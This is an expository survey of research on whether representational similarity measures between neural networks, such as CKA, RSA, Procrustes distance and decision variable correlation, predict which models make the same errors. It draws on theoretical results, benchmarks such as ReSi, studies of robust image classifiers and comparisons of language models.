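Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard language models almost never give two different prompts exactly the same final representation. A prompt's final representation changes smoothly with the model's weights. For any two different prompts, the weights that would make their representations identical form a vanishingly thin set, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Random starting weights fall outside this set with probability 1, and training by gradient descent does not move the model into it. In billions of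 comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same representation.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that if two representations contain the same information about the input, perfect readouts would make equivalent predictions from them on any task that depends only on the input. But any two language models whose final representations identify the prompt meet this condition, even if their weights are random. The theorem therefore cannot predict which of these models share errors. Almudévar and Ortega note that actual readouts may make different predictions. For practical comparisons, they count only the information that a limited class of readouts, such as linear ones, can extract.

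Near-merging is more realistic. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) describes pairs of long sequences, such as a row of ones and the same row with an extra one at the end. Under certain conditions, their final representations get closer as the sequences get longer, until the difference is too small for the computer's number format. A model that has to count the ones must then be wrong about at least one of the two sequences. This doesn't contradict Nikolaou and colleagues' proof, which assumes exact arithmetic and lists rounding as an exception. The weakness comes from the transformer design that most language models use, so separately trained models could share it.

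### How training can link representations to behaviour

Trained networks usually do have representations that reflect their task, but Braun and colleagues found that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise explains why. In their linear networks, both depend only on the product W₂W₁, so the elephant arrangement does as well as any other.

Noise in the weights is different because it disturbs each layer separately. In a network with one hidden neuron that must output its input unchanged, W₁ and W₂ are single numbers whose product is 1. If both weights have small random errors with variance σ², the output for an input of 1 has a variance of about σ²(W₁² + W₂²). This is 2σ² if both weights are 1, but about 100σ² if W₁ is 10 and W₂ is 0.1, even though the network computes the same function without noise.

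In larger networks, the solutions most robust to noise in the weights all have the same dot products between their representations of the training inputs. Two such networks trained on the same task therefore represent the training inputs alike, up to a rotation. But they can still respond differently to a new input that varies in a direction absent from the training data.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, had earlier found a related condition on how networks learn. Their linear networks learned properties of living things, such as that a canary can fly. Networks that started from small random weights ended up close to the solution with the smallest weights. Individual neurons differed between any two of these networks, but the dot products between items were nearly identical. For the smallest-weight solution,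 internal similarity also determines how similar the outputs are:

output similarity = (internal similarity)²

Each side is a table of dot products between all pairs of items, and squaring a table means multiplying it by itself as a matrix. If the network internally separates animals from plants with a strength of 4 and birds from fish with a strength of 1, the strengths in its outputs are 16 and 1. Networks that started from large random weights learned the same function, but their internal similarities differed from one network to another and did not match their behaviour.

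Even the exact relation does not determine the labels. Swapping "dog" and "cat" in all the outputs does not change the dot products between outputs, so two networks with the same internal similarities could give opposite answers. Training both networks on the same labels prevents this.

Saxe and colleagues also describe a case in which similar representations and shared errors do occur together. A network learns stronger distinctions in the training data sooner, so it separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Between these two steps, it represents a canary and a salmon almost identically, and its score for "a salmon can fly" rises before it falls again. Any two networks that start from small weights and learn from the same data go through this stage. If we stopped two such networks there, they would make the same mistake and have similar representations, because the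 data shaped both the mistake and the representations. The mathematics covers only linear networks, although Saxe and colleagues show that a nonlinear network learns distinctions in a similar order.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, point to the training method as another cause of similar representations. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a network's weights using small random samples of the data. They model it as minimising the training error plus a small penalty on the size of the adjustments. In their linear networks, almost all solutions with the lowest training error have mismatched representations. The penalty selects the rare solutions in which every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale, even if the networks differ in width and depth. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies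 Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports such a match in linear networks trained on differently transformed images of handwritten digits.

The proof assumes that the error remaining after training is random noise, unrelated to the input. Ziyin and Chuang note that the match is no longer perfect if that error depends on the input. A blind spot is an error of this kind, so the theorem does not cover networks with blind spots, which matter most for this question.

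### From shared answers back to representations

Similar answers might be a sign of similar representations, even if similar representations don't guarantee similar answers. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) examined this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for models that score each possible answer by a dot product, f(x) · g(y). In a language model, f(x) is the final representation of the prompt and g(y) is a list of numbers for the token y. Suppose two such models have final representations of the same size that use all the available directions. If their probabilities match exactly for every answer on every input, then one representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other.

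Two models can give nearly equal probabilities and still have dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that favour the same answers but arrange them differently in space, then increased the length of the lists g(y), which makes both models more certain. When the length rose from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the representations, after the best linear alignment, stayed at about 0.001.

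Models with almost the same loss can represent the same inputs differently, because the arrangement of a representation depends partly on how the model scores unlikely answers. Once "truck" has nearly all the probability, whether "ship" or "horse" ranks second hardly affects the loss. Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar effect in two training runs of the same image classifier. The two runs had almost the same test loss, but trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. These classifiers represented each picture with only two numbers, which may exaggerate the effect.

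Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that closeness does carry over if one compares logits, the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities. If both models give every answer a probability of at least some τ, KL divergence also limits the distance between logits, but only loosely:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 · (log τ)² / τ) · KL divergence

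With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. This makes the limit too loose to be useful in practice, and it is even weaker if only one of the models meets the condition on τ.

Distillation often trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. The result implies that such a student can reproduce the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, without having the same internal linear structure. Shared errors are therefore weak evidence of similar representations, even when one model learned directly from the other. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained to match logits rather than probabilities preserved more of the teacher's structure.

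### Converging on the truth or on a shared distortion

Huh and colleagues mention mistakes only briefly, when they discuss the consequences of convergence. They expect larger models to hallucinate less, or state fewer falsehoods, if they converge on an accurate model of reality, provided that the training data are diverse and lose little information about the world. Fewer errors alone would give no reason to think that the remaining ones will overlap more.

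The example with 100 questions shows how similarity can rise without any such overlap. In the version where both neurons have the same size, suppose the models' errors are independent. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, CKA is about 0.70. If each is wrong 1% of the time, CKA is about 0.96, only because each model is right more often.

For errors to be shared, both models have to depart from the truth in the same way. We can split a model's output into

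output = right answer + shared distortion + the model's own error

If the models' own errors are independent, only the shared distortion makes them fail together more often than chance. A gap in their shared training data could cause such a distortion. If nearly every wolf in the training pictures stands in snow, both models may treat snow as a sign of a wolf and mislabel the same huskies in snow as wolves. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, without exaggerating them, but two models that accurately reflect the same biased data will still share its bias.

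Comparing the models only with each other cannot show whether they have converged on the truth or on a distortion. In the example, CKA is 1 whether the models make no errors or both make the same ten. Finding out which is the case requires comparing their answers with the correct ones.

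## How well do similarity scores predict which models err together?

Two models can have a CKA of 0.99 and no errors in common, but such pairs may be rare among the models people train. If so, similarity scores could still predict which models err together. Klabunde and colleagues are doubtful, writing in their survey that one "generally cannot expect functional and representational measures to correlate". Most tests across many pairs of models have found positive but moderate correlations between similarity scores and behaviour, though hardly any of these tests counted shared errors.

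### Measures that overlook large losses

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed judging similarity measures by whether they respond to changes that affect what a model can do, and only to those changes.

In one experiment, Ding and colleagues damaged the last-layer representation of BERT, an early language model, by deleting some of its 768 principal components, the directions along which its activations vary. They deleted the components with the least variation first, and trained a probe on the rest to judge whether a film review was positive. They counted the damage as detected once the damaged representation differed more from the original than the representations of two BERTs with different random seeds differ from each other.

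CKA detected no difference until 97% of the components were gone. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). Procrustes distance detected a difference with about 85% removed, when accuracy was 70%. CKA detects the change so late because it depends mostly on the largest components. In the earlier example with 100 questions, we could delete the neuron that decides the answer, and the CKA between the representations before and after would still be 0.994.

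Ding and colleagues then built a more general test. They take a set of representations and use the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For every other representation, they compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy. A rank correlation measures how closely the ranking by distance matches the ranking by accuracy difference. It is 1 if the rankings match exactly and near 0 if they are unrelated.

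| What varies | Task on which accuracy differs | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training seed of BERT | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning seed of BERT | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of BERT | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of BERT | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 |
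| Training seed of an image classifier | Corrupted pictures | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Accuracy changes a lot from layer to layer, so the correlations near 0.9 mainly show that both measures distinguish early layers from late ones. The result for word overlap is more relevant. In that task, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, as in "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge". A model with the blind spot of treating shared words as a sign of implication gets nearly all such pairs wrong. One hundred BERTs that differed only in fine-tuning (the last stage of training, on the task itself) had accuracies from 0% to almost 60% on these pairs. Ding and colleagues compared the BERTs' representations of ordinary sentence pairs, on which the models perform about equally well. Similarity on ordinary text therefore carried some information about a blind spot that ordinary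 test scores would not reveal.

No measure did well on the three harder tests. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little on those tests, or that two sources of randomness are harder to track than one.

The test compares only accuracy, so models P and Q from the hypothetical exam would also count as behaving identically, even though they never fail together.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

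Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a benchmark that covers 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. For each architecture and dataset, they trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, which gives 45 pairs. Across these pairs, they correlated the similarity of the final hidden layers with the difference in accuracy and with the difference in predictions. They measured the difference in predictions by the share of inputs on which the top answers differ and by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two models' probabilities are.

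The table shows rank correlations for a graph model (which classifies the nodes of a network), BERT on film reviews, and the image classifier ResNet18. The figures for predictions use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A positive number means pairs of models with more similar representations also behave more alike. The last measure is a variant of nearest-neighbour overlap that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear on at least one of the two models' lists.

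| Measure | Accuracy: graph | Accuracy: language | Accuracy: vision | Predictions: graph | Predictions: language | Predictions: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| RSA | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Similarity scores track predictions better than they track accuracy, at least for the graph and language models. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 means that when we pick two pairs of models at random, the pair with more similar representations also has more similar predictions about two times in three. At 0.3, which is typical of the better measures for ResNet18, this happens about 60% of the time.

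The 45 pairs also provide less evidence than 45 independent pairs would, because they all come from the same ten models. Even with 45 independent pairs, a correlation below about 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

For yes-no tasks such as the film reviews, we can get from disagreement to shared errors. Two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and they disagree on a share D of the inputs, then

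share on which both are wrong = (p₁ + p₂ − D) / 2

If two models sort reviews into two classes, are each wrong 10% of the time and disagree on 8% of reviews, they are both wrong on 6%. If they disagree on 18%, they are both wrong on 1%, the rate expected by chance. So when accuracy is fixed, a score that predicts disagreement on a two-class task also predicts shared errors. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a less direct measure because it also reflects differences in confidence between models that give the same answer. With a hundred classes, two models can also disagree when both are wrong, so accuracy and disagreement no longer determine how often they err together.

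In another ReSi test, which bears on blind spots, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues planted artificial clues to the right label in the training data and varied how reliable the clues were between groups of models. Models trained with reliable clues can learn to depend on them and then fail when the clues mislead. A good measure should rate models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. For ResNet18, both CKA and RSA separated the groups perfectly, scoring 1.00. For BERT, CKA scored only 0.38, and the best measures, all of which compare neighbours, scored 0.64. Similarity scores can therefore be used to detect that two image classifiers rely on the same shortcut, but they worked much less well for a language model.

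No measure was best everywhere. Across all six tests in the benchmark, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

### Comparing several layers at once

One possible reason for the modest correlations is that each score compares a single layer of each network. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combined several layers into one comparison. They turn each layer's table of similarities between inputs into a table of probabilities P, which describes a random walk that tends to step from an input to a similar one. Then they multiply the tables:

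P(network) = P(layer n) · … · P(layer 2) · P(layer 1)

With two layers, the walk is likely to lead from a dog to a wolf only if some third input is close to the dog in one layer and close to the wolf in the other. Similarities that appear in just one layer therefore count for less. Finally, the two networks' combined tables are compared using CKA or distance correlation, a related measure.

This test used the ReSi models. The table gives the best rank correlation from the 24 older measures and the better one from the two multi-layer measures.

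| Models | Behaviour | CKA | Best older measure | Best multi-layer measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Accuracy | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| BERT | Predictions | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| SmolLM2 | Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| SmolLM2 | Predictions | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| ResNet18 | Accuracy | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| ResNet101 | Accuracy | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| VGG11 | Accuracy | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
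| VGG19 | Accuracy | −0.20 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, showed the strongest link between internal similarity and predictions in any of these tests, at 0.74. At that level, betting on the more similar pair would be right about 77% of the time. The new version of CKA also raised the rank correlation on Ding and colleagues' hardest language tests, from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers.

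These gains may be somewhat overstated. Khandaita and Gerken found that layers spread across the whole network worked best for accuracy and the deepest layers worked best for predictions. If they chose the layers by their results on the same 45 pairs, the scores would probably be lower on new models. The best older measure also changes from row to row, and nobody can know in advance which of 24 measures will do best.

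### Comparing only what the task needs

Features irrelevant to the answer can dominate CKA. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) tried to design a measure that leaves them out. They built it to compare image classifiers with monkey brains, but it works for any two models.

To compare two models on dogs and cats, Qian and colleagues reduce each model's representation to its 25 largest components and find the direction that best separates the dogs from the cats. A picture's position along this direction is its decision variable. A cat far to the cat side is easy for that model, and one near the middle is borderline. Decision variable correlation (DVC) is the correlation between the two models' decision variables. They compute it separately for the dogs and for the cats, then average over all pairs of classes.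 If they mixed the classes, any two accurate models would correlate just because both put dogs on one side and cats on the other. They also correct for noise by dividing the correlation between the two models by the correlation between two halves of the same model's neurons.

In the example with 100 questions, DVC ignores the length neuron because question length does not help separate yes from no. DVC is therefore about −0.11, which equals the error correlation, while CKA is 0.99.

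Qian and colleagues applied DVC to 43 ImageNet classifiers, using 3,200 pictures of eight kinds of object. Pairs of models from the same family scored substantially higher than pairs from different families. Nine adversarially trained models scored even higher with each other, averaging 0.69 despite their different architectures, but much lower with the standard models. Training can therefore matter more than architecture in determining which pictures are hard for a model.

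DVC also correlated strongly with error consistency across pairs of models, so pairs with a high DVC tended to err on the same pictures. This comes close to the link in question, but Qian and colleagues counted the errors of new linear readouts trained on each network's representations, not the errors of the networks themselves. DVC also depends on a linear readout of those representations, so some of the correlation is built in. The result supports the narrower claim that models with similar task-relevant representations make similar errors if their readouts are trained in the same way.

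Qian and colleagues also criticise error consistency itself. If two models' accuracies differ by d, their error consistency cannot exceed

(1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

For models 20 percentage points apart, this is 0.62. A low value can therefore reflect a gap in ability more than a difference in which inputs are hard for each model. Shared biases in the readout can instead raise error consistency without changing DVC, for example when two models both tend to answer "dog" when unsure. Qian and colleagues traced some of the very high values between image classifiers in earlier work to such biases, which came from the way researchers had merged ImageNet's thousand classes into a few broad ones.

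Ignoring these habits makes sense when comparing representations. But someone who uses one model to check another needs to count the errors these habits cause, and a measure based only on representations will miss those errors.

### When language models work together

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) related CKA to behaviour across 23 current open-weight language models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself, they computed CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other and averaged the results.

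The models then played games together. In one, a model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and its partner tried to guess the word. Correct guesses rose by about 66% from the lowest similarity to the highest. Pairs with higher CKA also earned more in two games about sharing money. In creative tasks, the two models brainstormed together before each wrote a story or a haiku. Pairs with higher CKA produced fewer distinct responses, but the quality was no different.

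Some models do well with any partner, so Potter and colleagues fitted a regression that gives each model its own effect:

outcome(i, j) = α + β · CKA(i, j) + uᵢ + vⱼ + noise

Here uᵢ and vⱼ account for whatever is typical of models i and j, and β measures what similarity adds. β remained significant after controlling for the gap between the models' scores on a knowledge test and, in a separate analysis, for shared family, shared tokenizer, difference in size, and whether a model was paired with itself.

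None of these outcomes is an error rate. Models that associate the same words may be better at guessing a partner's word, and they might also share misconceptions, but Potter and colleagues did not compare wrong answers. The link between similarity and behaviour was strongest for the first third of the layers, which they attribute to a shared grounding in word meanings. Errors may depend more on later layers, since Khandaita and Gerken found that the deepest layers were the best guide to predictions.

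Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, two sizes of the same Google model, had the lowest CKA of all 276 pairs. They scored 0.106, while Phi-4 paired with itself scored 0.92. They were still the least similar pair, at 0.288, when Potter and colleagues matched each layer with its closest counterpart. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that models from the same developer and with the same architecture tend to agree more when both are wrong. Either these two models are an exception or CKA understates their similarity, perhaps because a few very large activations dominate the score. Comparing their wrong answers would help to decide between these explanations.

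### Predicting shared errors from text alone

Tieman and Markou did predict shared wrong answers, but without looking inside the models. They wanted to know how differently two models produce their text, as opposed to how much the meaning differs. Their tool is file compression. Let C(x) be the size of a text x after compression, and let xy be the two texts joined together. The compression distance is

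(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two responses compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 bytes together, the distance is (150 − 100)/120 = 0.42. If they had nothing in common, they would compress to about 220 bytes together and the distance would be 1.

Two texts can also compress well together just because they use the same characters equally often. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters within each response and measured the distance again. They kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance did not predict. This remainder reflects the order and structure of the text within each response.

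They computed this diversity score from the responses of 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how often each of the 703 pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, corrected for chance. More diverse pairs tended to share fewer wrong answers. The average partial rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), holding fixed the models' average accuracy, the gap between their accuracies, and the difference in meaning between their responses.

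The correlation between the diversity score and shared errors was negative on all ten benchmarks and strongest on two very difficult ones, Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and GPQA-Diamond (−0.340). But it was weak on average. Between two otherwise comparable pairs, the more diverse one would share fewer wrong answers only about 57% of the time. With better measures of meaning, the average weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13, and without the shuffling step, the sign reversed. However, when Tieman and Markou removed each model's general tendencies from both the diversity score and the shared errors, the correlation strengthened to between −0.25 and −0.34, which suggests the score captures something about particular pairs.

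Even a weak predictor can be useful for choosing a panel. Tieman and Markou picked the 200 most diverse of all possible five-model panels and let each decide by majority vote. These panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for random panels of equally capable models.

### The missing test

A search found no study that compares internal similarity with shared wrong answers across many pairs of current language models while holding accuracy fixed. Usama and Chang come closest. They measured CKA and correctness for 91 pairs of language models, but compared groups of problems rather than pairs of models. Gorbett and colleagues measured how strongly probes' errors correlate between models, which is different from how similar the representations are. Within single models, *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) found that the more a Qwen3 model's answers in two languages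 agree, the more alike its representations of the same sentences in those languages tend to be.

The missing test could use the regression from Potter and colleagues, with shared wrong answers as the outcome and accuracy as an additional control. Kim and colleagues found that characteristics such as developer, architecture, size and accuracy explain between 34% and 62% of the variation in how often two models' wrong answers match. Most of these characteristics are easy to look up, so a measure of internal similarity such as CKA would be worth computing only if it improved on their predictions.

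How well similarity scores predict shared errors could depend heavily on the measure. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, used a version of RSA that can give more weight to nearby inputs to compare 16 language models. On ordinary web text, the average score was about 0.53 over all pairs of inputs but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. If models confuse inputs mainly when they represent them as close together, the lower score may be more relevant to shared errors.

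Lack of access to model weights is a harder limit. Outside researchers cannot compute CKA between GPT and Claude, and neither company has the other's weights. Goel and colleagues compared outputs partly because this works for models whose weights are not public. For open models, Potter and colleagues already have CKA scores for 276 pairs, so someone would only need to give the same 23 models a shared set of questions and compare their wrong answers.

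## Where do models with similar representations still give different answers?

Similarity scores predict behaviour only moderately well across pairs of models, so some pairs must represent inputs alike and still answer differently. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich measured both representations and answers in the same image classifiers, and Usama and Chang did so in language models. These paired measurements help to locate where the differences arise. Other researchers have joined parts of two networks to test whether one can use the other's representations.

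### The claim that robust classifiers are interchangeable

Features that usually occur together can make two networks seem more alike than they are. In *A Better Index of Similarity*, Haydn Jones describes one classifier that recognises cats by their ears and another that recognises them by their tails. Most pictures of cats show both, so the two detectors are active on mostly the same pictures. The classifiers then have a high CKA similarity score even though they rely on different features.

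Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, designed a method to remove this effect. They start with a picture from another class, such as a toucan, and change its pixels step by step until a network represents it in nearly the same way as a chosen picture of a cat. With the classifier that relies on tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail. The classifier that relies on ears detects no cat ears in this "inverted" picture, so the two networks no longer seem alike. The method resembles the one for making metamers, but starts from a real picture instead of noise.

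Nine architectures trained on ImageNet had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary pictures and much lower scores on inverted ones. Similarity rose after adversarial training, which makes networks robust to small, misleading changes. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, whatever their architecture. If so, researchers could learn about all robust networks by studying one, and we might also expect these networks to give the same answers.

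### Representations grew more alike while agreement fell

Klabunde and colleagues tested this expectation on up to seven architectures at five levels of robustness. The level, ε, is the size of the largest change made to the training pictures, and ranges from 0 (standard training) to 3. They compared the networks' final hidden layers using four measures, including CKA, Procrustes distance and a version of neighbour overlap.

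On the full ImageNet dataset, more robust classifiers had more similar representations by all four measures, as Jones and colleagues had found. But pairs of more robust classifiers gave the same answer on a smaller share of ordinary pictures than less robust pairs did.

Part of this fall is expected, because robust training lowers accuracy. The seven classifiers averaged 75.6% accuracy after standard training and 63.0% after robust training at ε = 3. The next table shows how much the lower accuracy matters for two of them, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The last three rows can be calculated from the accuracies alone.

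| | Standard training | Robust training (ε = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy of VGG-16 | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| Highest possible agreement | 98% | 94% |
| Both right if errors are independent | 56% | 36% |
| Lowest possible agreement | 49% | 20% |

Less accurate classifiers have fewer right answers to agree on, and with a thousand classes, two wrong answers rarely match by chance. Klabunde and colleagues report that agreement rose with robustness relative to the range between its lowest and highest possible values, though they consider the lowest value unrealistic. So the fall in raw agreement does not establish that the robust classifiers' errors became less correlated, and the study did not count shared errors. The study does show that the classifiers are not interchangeable, since their agreement stayed well below the maximum.

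Klabunde and colleagues tested whether the disagreements came from a minority of pictures that the classifiers represent differently, which an average over all pictures would hide. For pairs of the most robust classifiers, they measured similarity separately on pictures where the two classifiers agreed and pictures where they disagreed. The three global measures, including CKA and Procrustes distance, gave higher similarity where the classifiers disagreed. Neighbour overlap was lower there, but typically by less than one neighbour out of ten.

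The higher CKA is hard to interpret because CKA's chance level rises as the number of inputs shrinks. If the classifiers disagree on a minority of pictures, that smaller group would score higher by chance alone. Neighbour overlap is less affected, and it also shows that the representations differ only slightly more on pictures where the answers differ.

The trend in representations did not hold on two other datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet). On both, only neighbour overlap rose significantly with robustness. Similarity was high overall on ImageNet100 but not on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet100 test used only four architectures, or six pairs at each robustness level, so it could easily have missed a real trend.

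Results were more consistent on inverted pictures, where more robust classifiers had more similar representations on all three datasets and their predictions also agreed more. Robust classifiers therefore seem to rely on more similar features, but they can still weigh those features differently on ordinary pictures, where many features occur together.

### Retraining the last layer

Since the representations hardly differed between agreements and disagreements, Klabunde and colleagues suspected that the disagreements came from the final classification layer, the only part of the network after the representations. In the most robust ImageNet classifiers, they replaced this layer with a new linear layer with random weights and trained only the new layer on ImageNet for 30 passes through the data.

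The retrained classifiers agreed with each other more than the original robust classifiers did, and more than standard classifiers do, except in a group of pairs that included a retrained ResNet-18, which performed poorly. The new layers were less accurate than the ones they replaced, but lower accuracy usually reduces agreement, so it cannot explain the higher agreement.

Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original readouts diverged because a network's lower layers settle before its higher ones. While the lower layers are still changing, the final layer learns from representations that differ between networks. By the time the representations have become similar, little training may be left for the readouts to do the same.

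Convexity is another reason to expect more agreement after retraining. When only a linear layer learns and the representations stay fixed, the usual training objective is convex, so it has no separate valleys where two training runs could get stuck. Similar representations with the same labels should therefore lead to similar readouts, which is not guaranteed when all layers learn together.

The experiment shows that much of the disagreement could be removed without changing the representations, but it does not prove that timing was the cause. The original readouts had learned from adversarially altered pictures, whereas the new ones learned from the standard training set, and this change may account for some of the gain in agreement. The new readouts were also somewhat less robust.

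### Language models look most alike on problems they fail

Usama and Chang used 14 language models with at most 14 billion parameters for their main comparison, and two larger models as a check. They used 200 problems each on mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

A problem counted as hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it and easy if at least ten did. Averaged over the 91 pairs of models, CKA was higher on the 201 hard problems (0.897) than on the 224 easy ones (0.830). Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. The gap in CKA was almost the same for the two larger models, and wider for four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

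This fits poorly with the Platonic representation hypothesis. If models' representations become more alike because they capture reality, we would expect them to be most alike where the models answer correctly.

Mathematics did fit that expectation, however, because CKA there was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

| Field | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy problems |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
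| Truthfulness | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows only a few correct methods, so models that succeed have to compute in similar ways, while models can solve questions in the other fields by several methods. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. If it is right, formal logic should behave like mathematics, which others could test.

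They also sorted the problems for each pair of models by the answers the two models gave.

| Problems on which the two models | CKA |
|---|---|
| are both right | 0.897 |
| give the same answer | 0.906 |
| are split, with one right and one wrong | 0.935 |
| give different answers | 0.951 |
| are both wrong | 0.959 |

The same table shows that in 83 of the 91 model pairs, representations were more similar where the two answers differed than where they matched. The representations are also most alike where a second opinion would be most useful, which Usama and Chang describe as "shared confusion", and this can be read as a warning about panels of models. But two models can process a difficult question in much the same way and still give different answers, in which case comparing the answers would reveal the problem.

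The readings are compatible, but deciding how much each matters would require another row in the table, for problems on which both models gave the same wrong answer. Only these are shared errors in the strict sense, and the table groups them under "both wrong" with problems on which the models gave different wrong answers.

### How much weight the scores can bear

These comparisons all use different groups of problems, and CKA depends on the number and choice of problems as well as on the models. With 2,048 neurons, two tables of random numbers would score about 0.91 on 201 inputs and 0.90 on 224. That difference of 0.01 is too small to explain the gap between hard and easy problems. But random numbers could score as high as 0.897, so that score by itself is weak evidence of similarity. The chance level for real activations is lower, but Usama and Chang did not subtract it. They also report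 a CKA of 0.912 for the five problems that every model solved, which means very little because random tables with five rows would score above 0.99.

Within a single field, the groups are smaller and may differ more in size. If 30 science questions were hard and 120 were easy, random tables would score 0.99 on the hard ones and 0.94 on the easy ones, a gap of 0.04 in the direction the study found. If most of the mathematics problems were hard for these models, chance would push that field's gap the other way, which is also the direction the study found. Usama and Chang got stable results when they repeated their analysis on random subsets of the problems, but a random subset shrinks the hard and easy groups together, so this does not test whether unequal group sizes produce the gaps.

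The mix of problems in each group also matters. Any language model will probably represent an arithmetic word problem very differently from an unfinished description of an everyday scene, and CKA mostly reflects such large differences. A group that mixes several fields evenly may therefore score higher than one dominated by a single field, even if the models are no more alike on any particular field. The four gaps in the table average only +0.02, less than a third of the 0.067 gap for all fields together, which suggests that the mix contributes a good deal to the overall result.

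The proposed mechanism has a similar weakness. In a transformer, each attention head combines information from earlier tokens, giving token i a weight aᵢ. The entropy of these weights,

H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

is 0 if all the weight is on one token and highest if it is spread evenly over all of them. In six models, Usama and Chang found higher entropy on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in size. They argue that spread-out attention averages over the whole prompt, which gives similar results in any model. But the maximum entropy for n tokens is log n, so longer prompts allow higher entropy, and harder problems may simply be longer. They present this evidence as correlational.

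Usama and Chang's comparison with untrained models is the most serious challenge to reading high CKA as a sign of shared understanding. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models, and their nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher (0.592 compared with 0.435). Usama and Chang infer that the shared transformer design makes models similar from the start and that training makes them less alike. Alternatively, untrained networks may mostly preserve simple properties of the prompt, such as which words it contains, that are much the same for every network. Under either explanation, the untrained models have learned nothing and can only answer at random, so high similarity alone cannot be evidence that two models share a misconception.

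### Early layers and late layers

Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers into two stages. The average CKA was 0.875 in the earlier stage and 0.274 in the later one, and 89 of the 91 model pairs had a gap of more than 0.40. They conclude that models encode questions in largely similar ways but differ in how they turn them into answers. When they asked the models to reason step by step, the average gap narrowed from 0.60 to 0.52.

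If this holds, it would explain how models with similar representations can give different answers. Someone who compared only the middle layers would find two models very similar and miss the processing that makes them differ.

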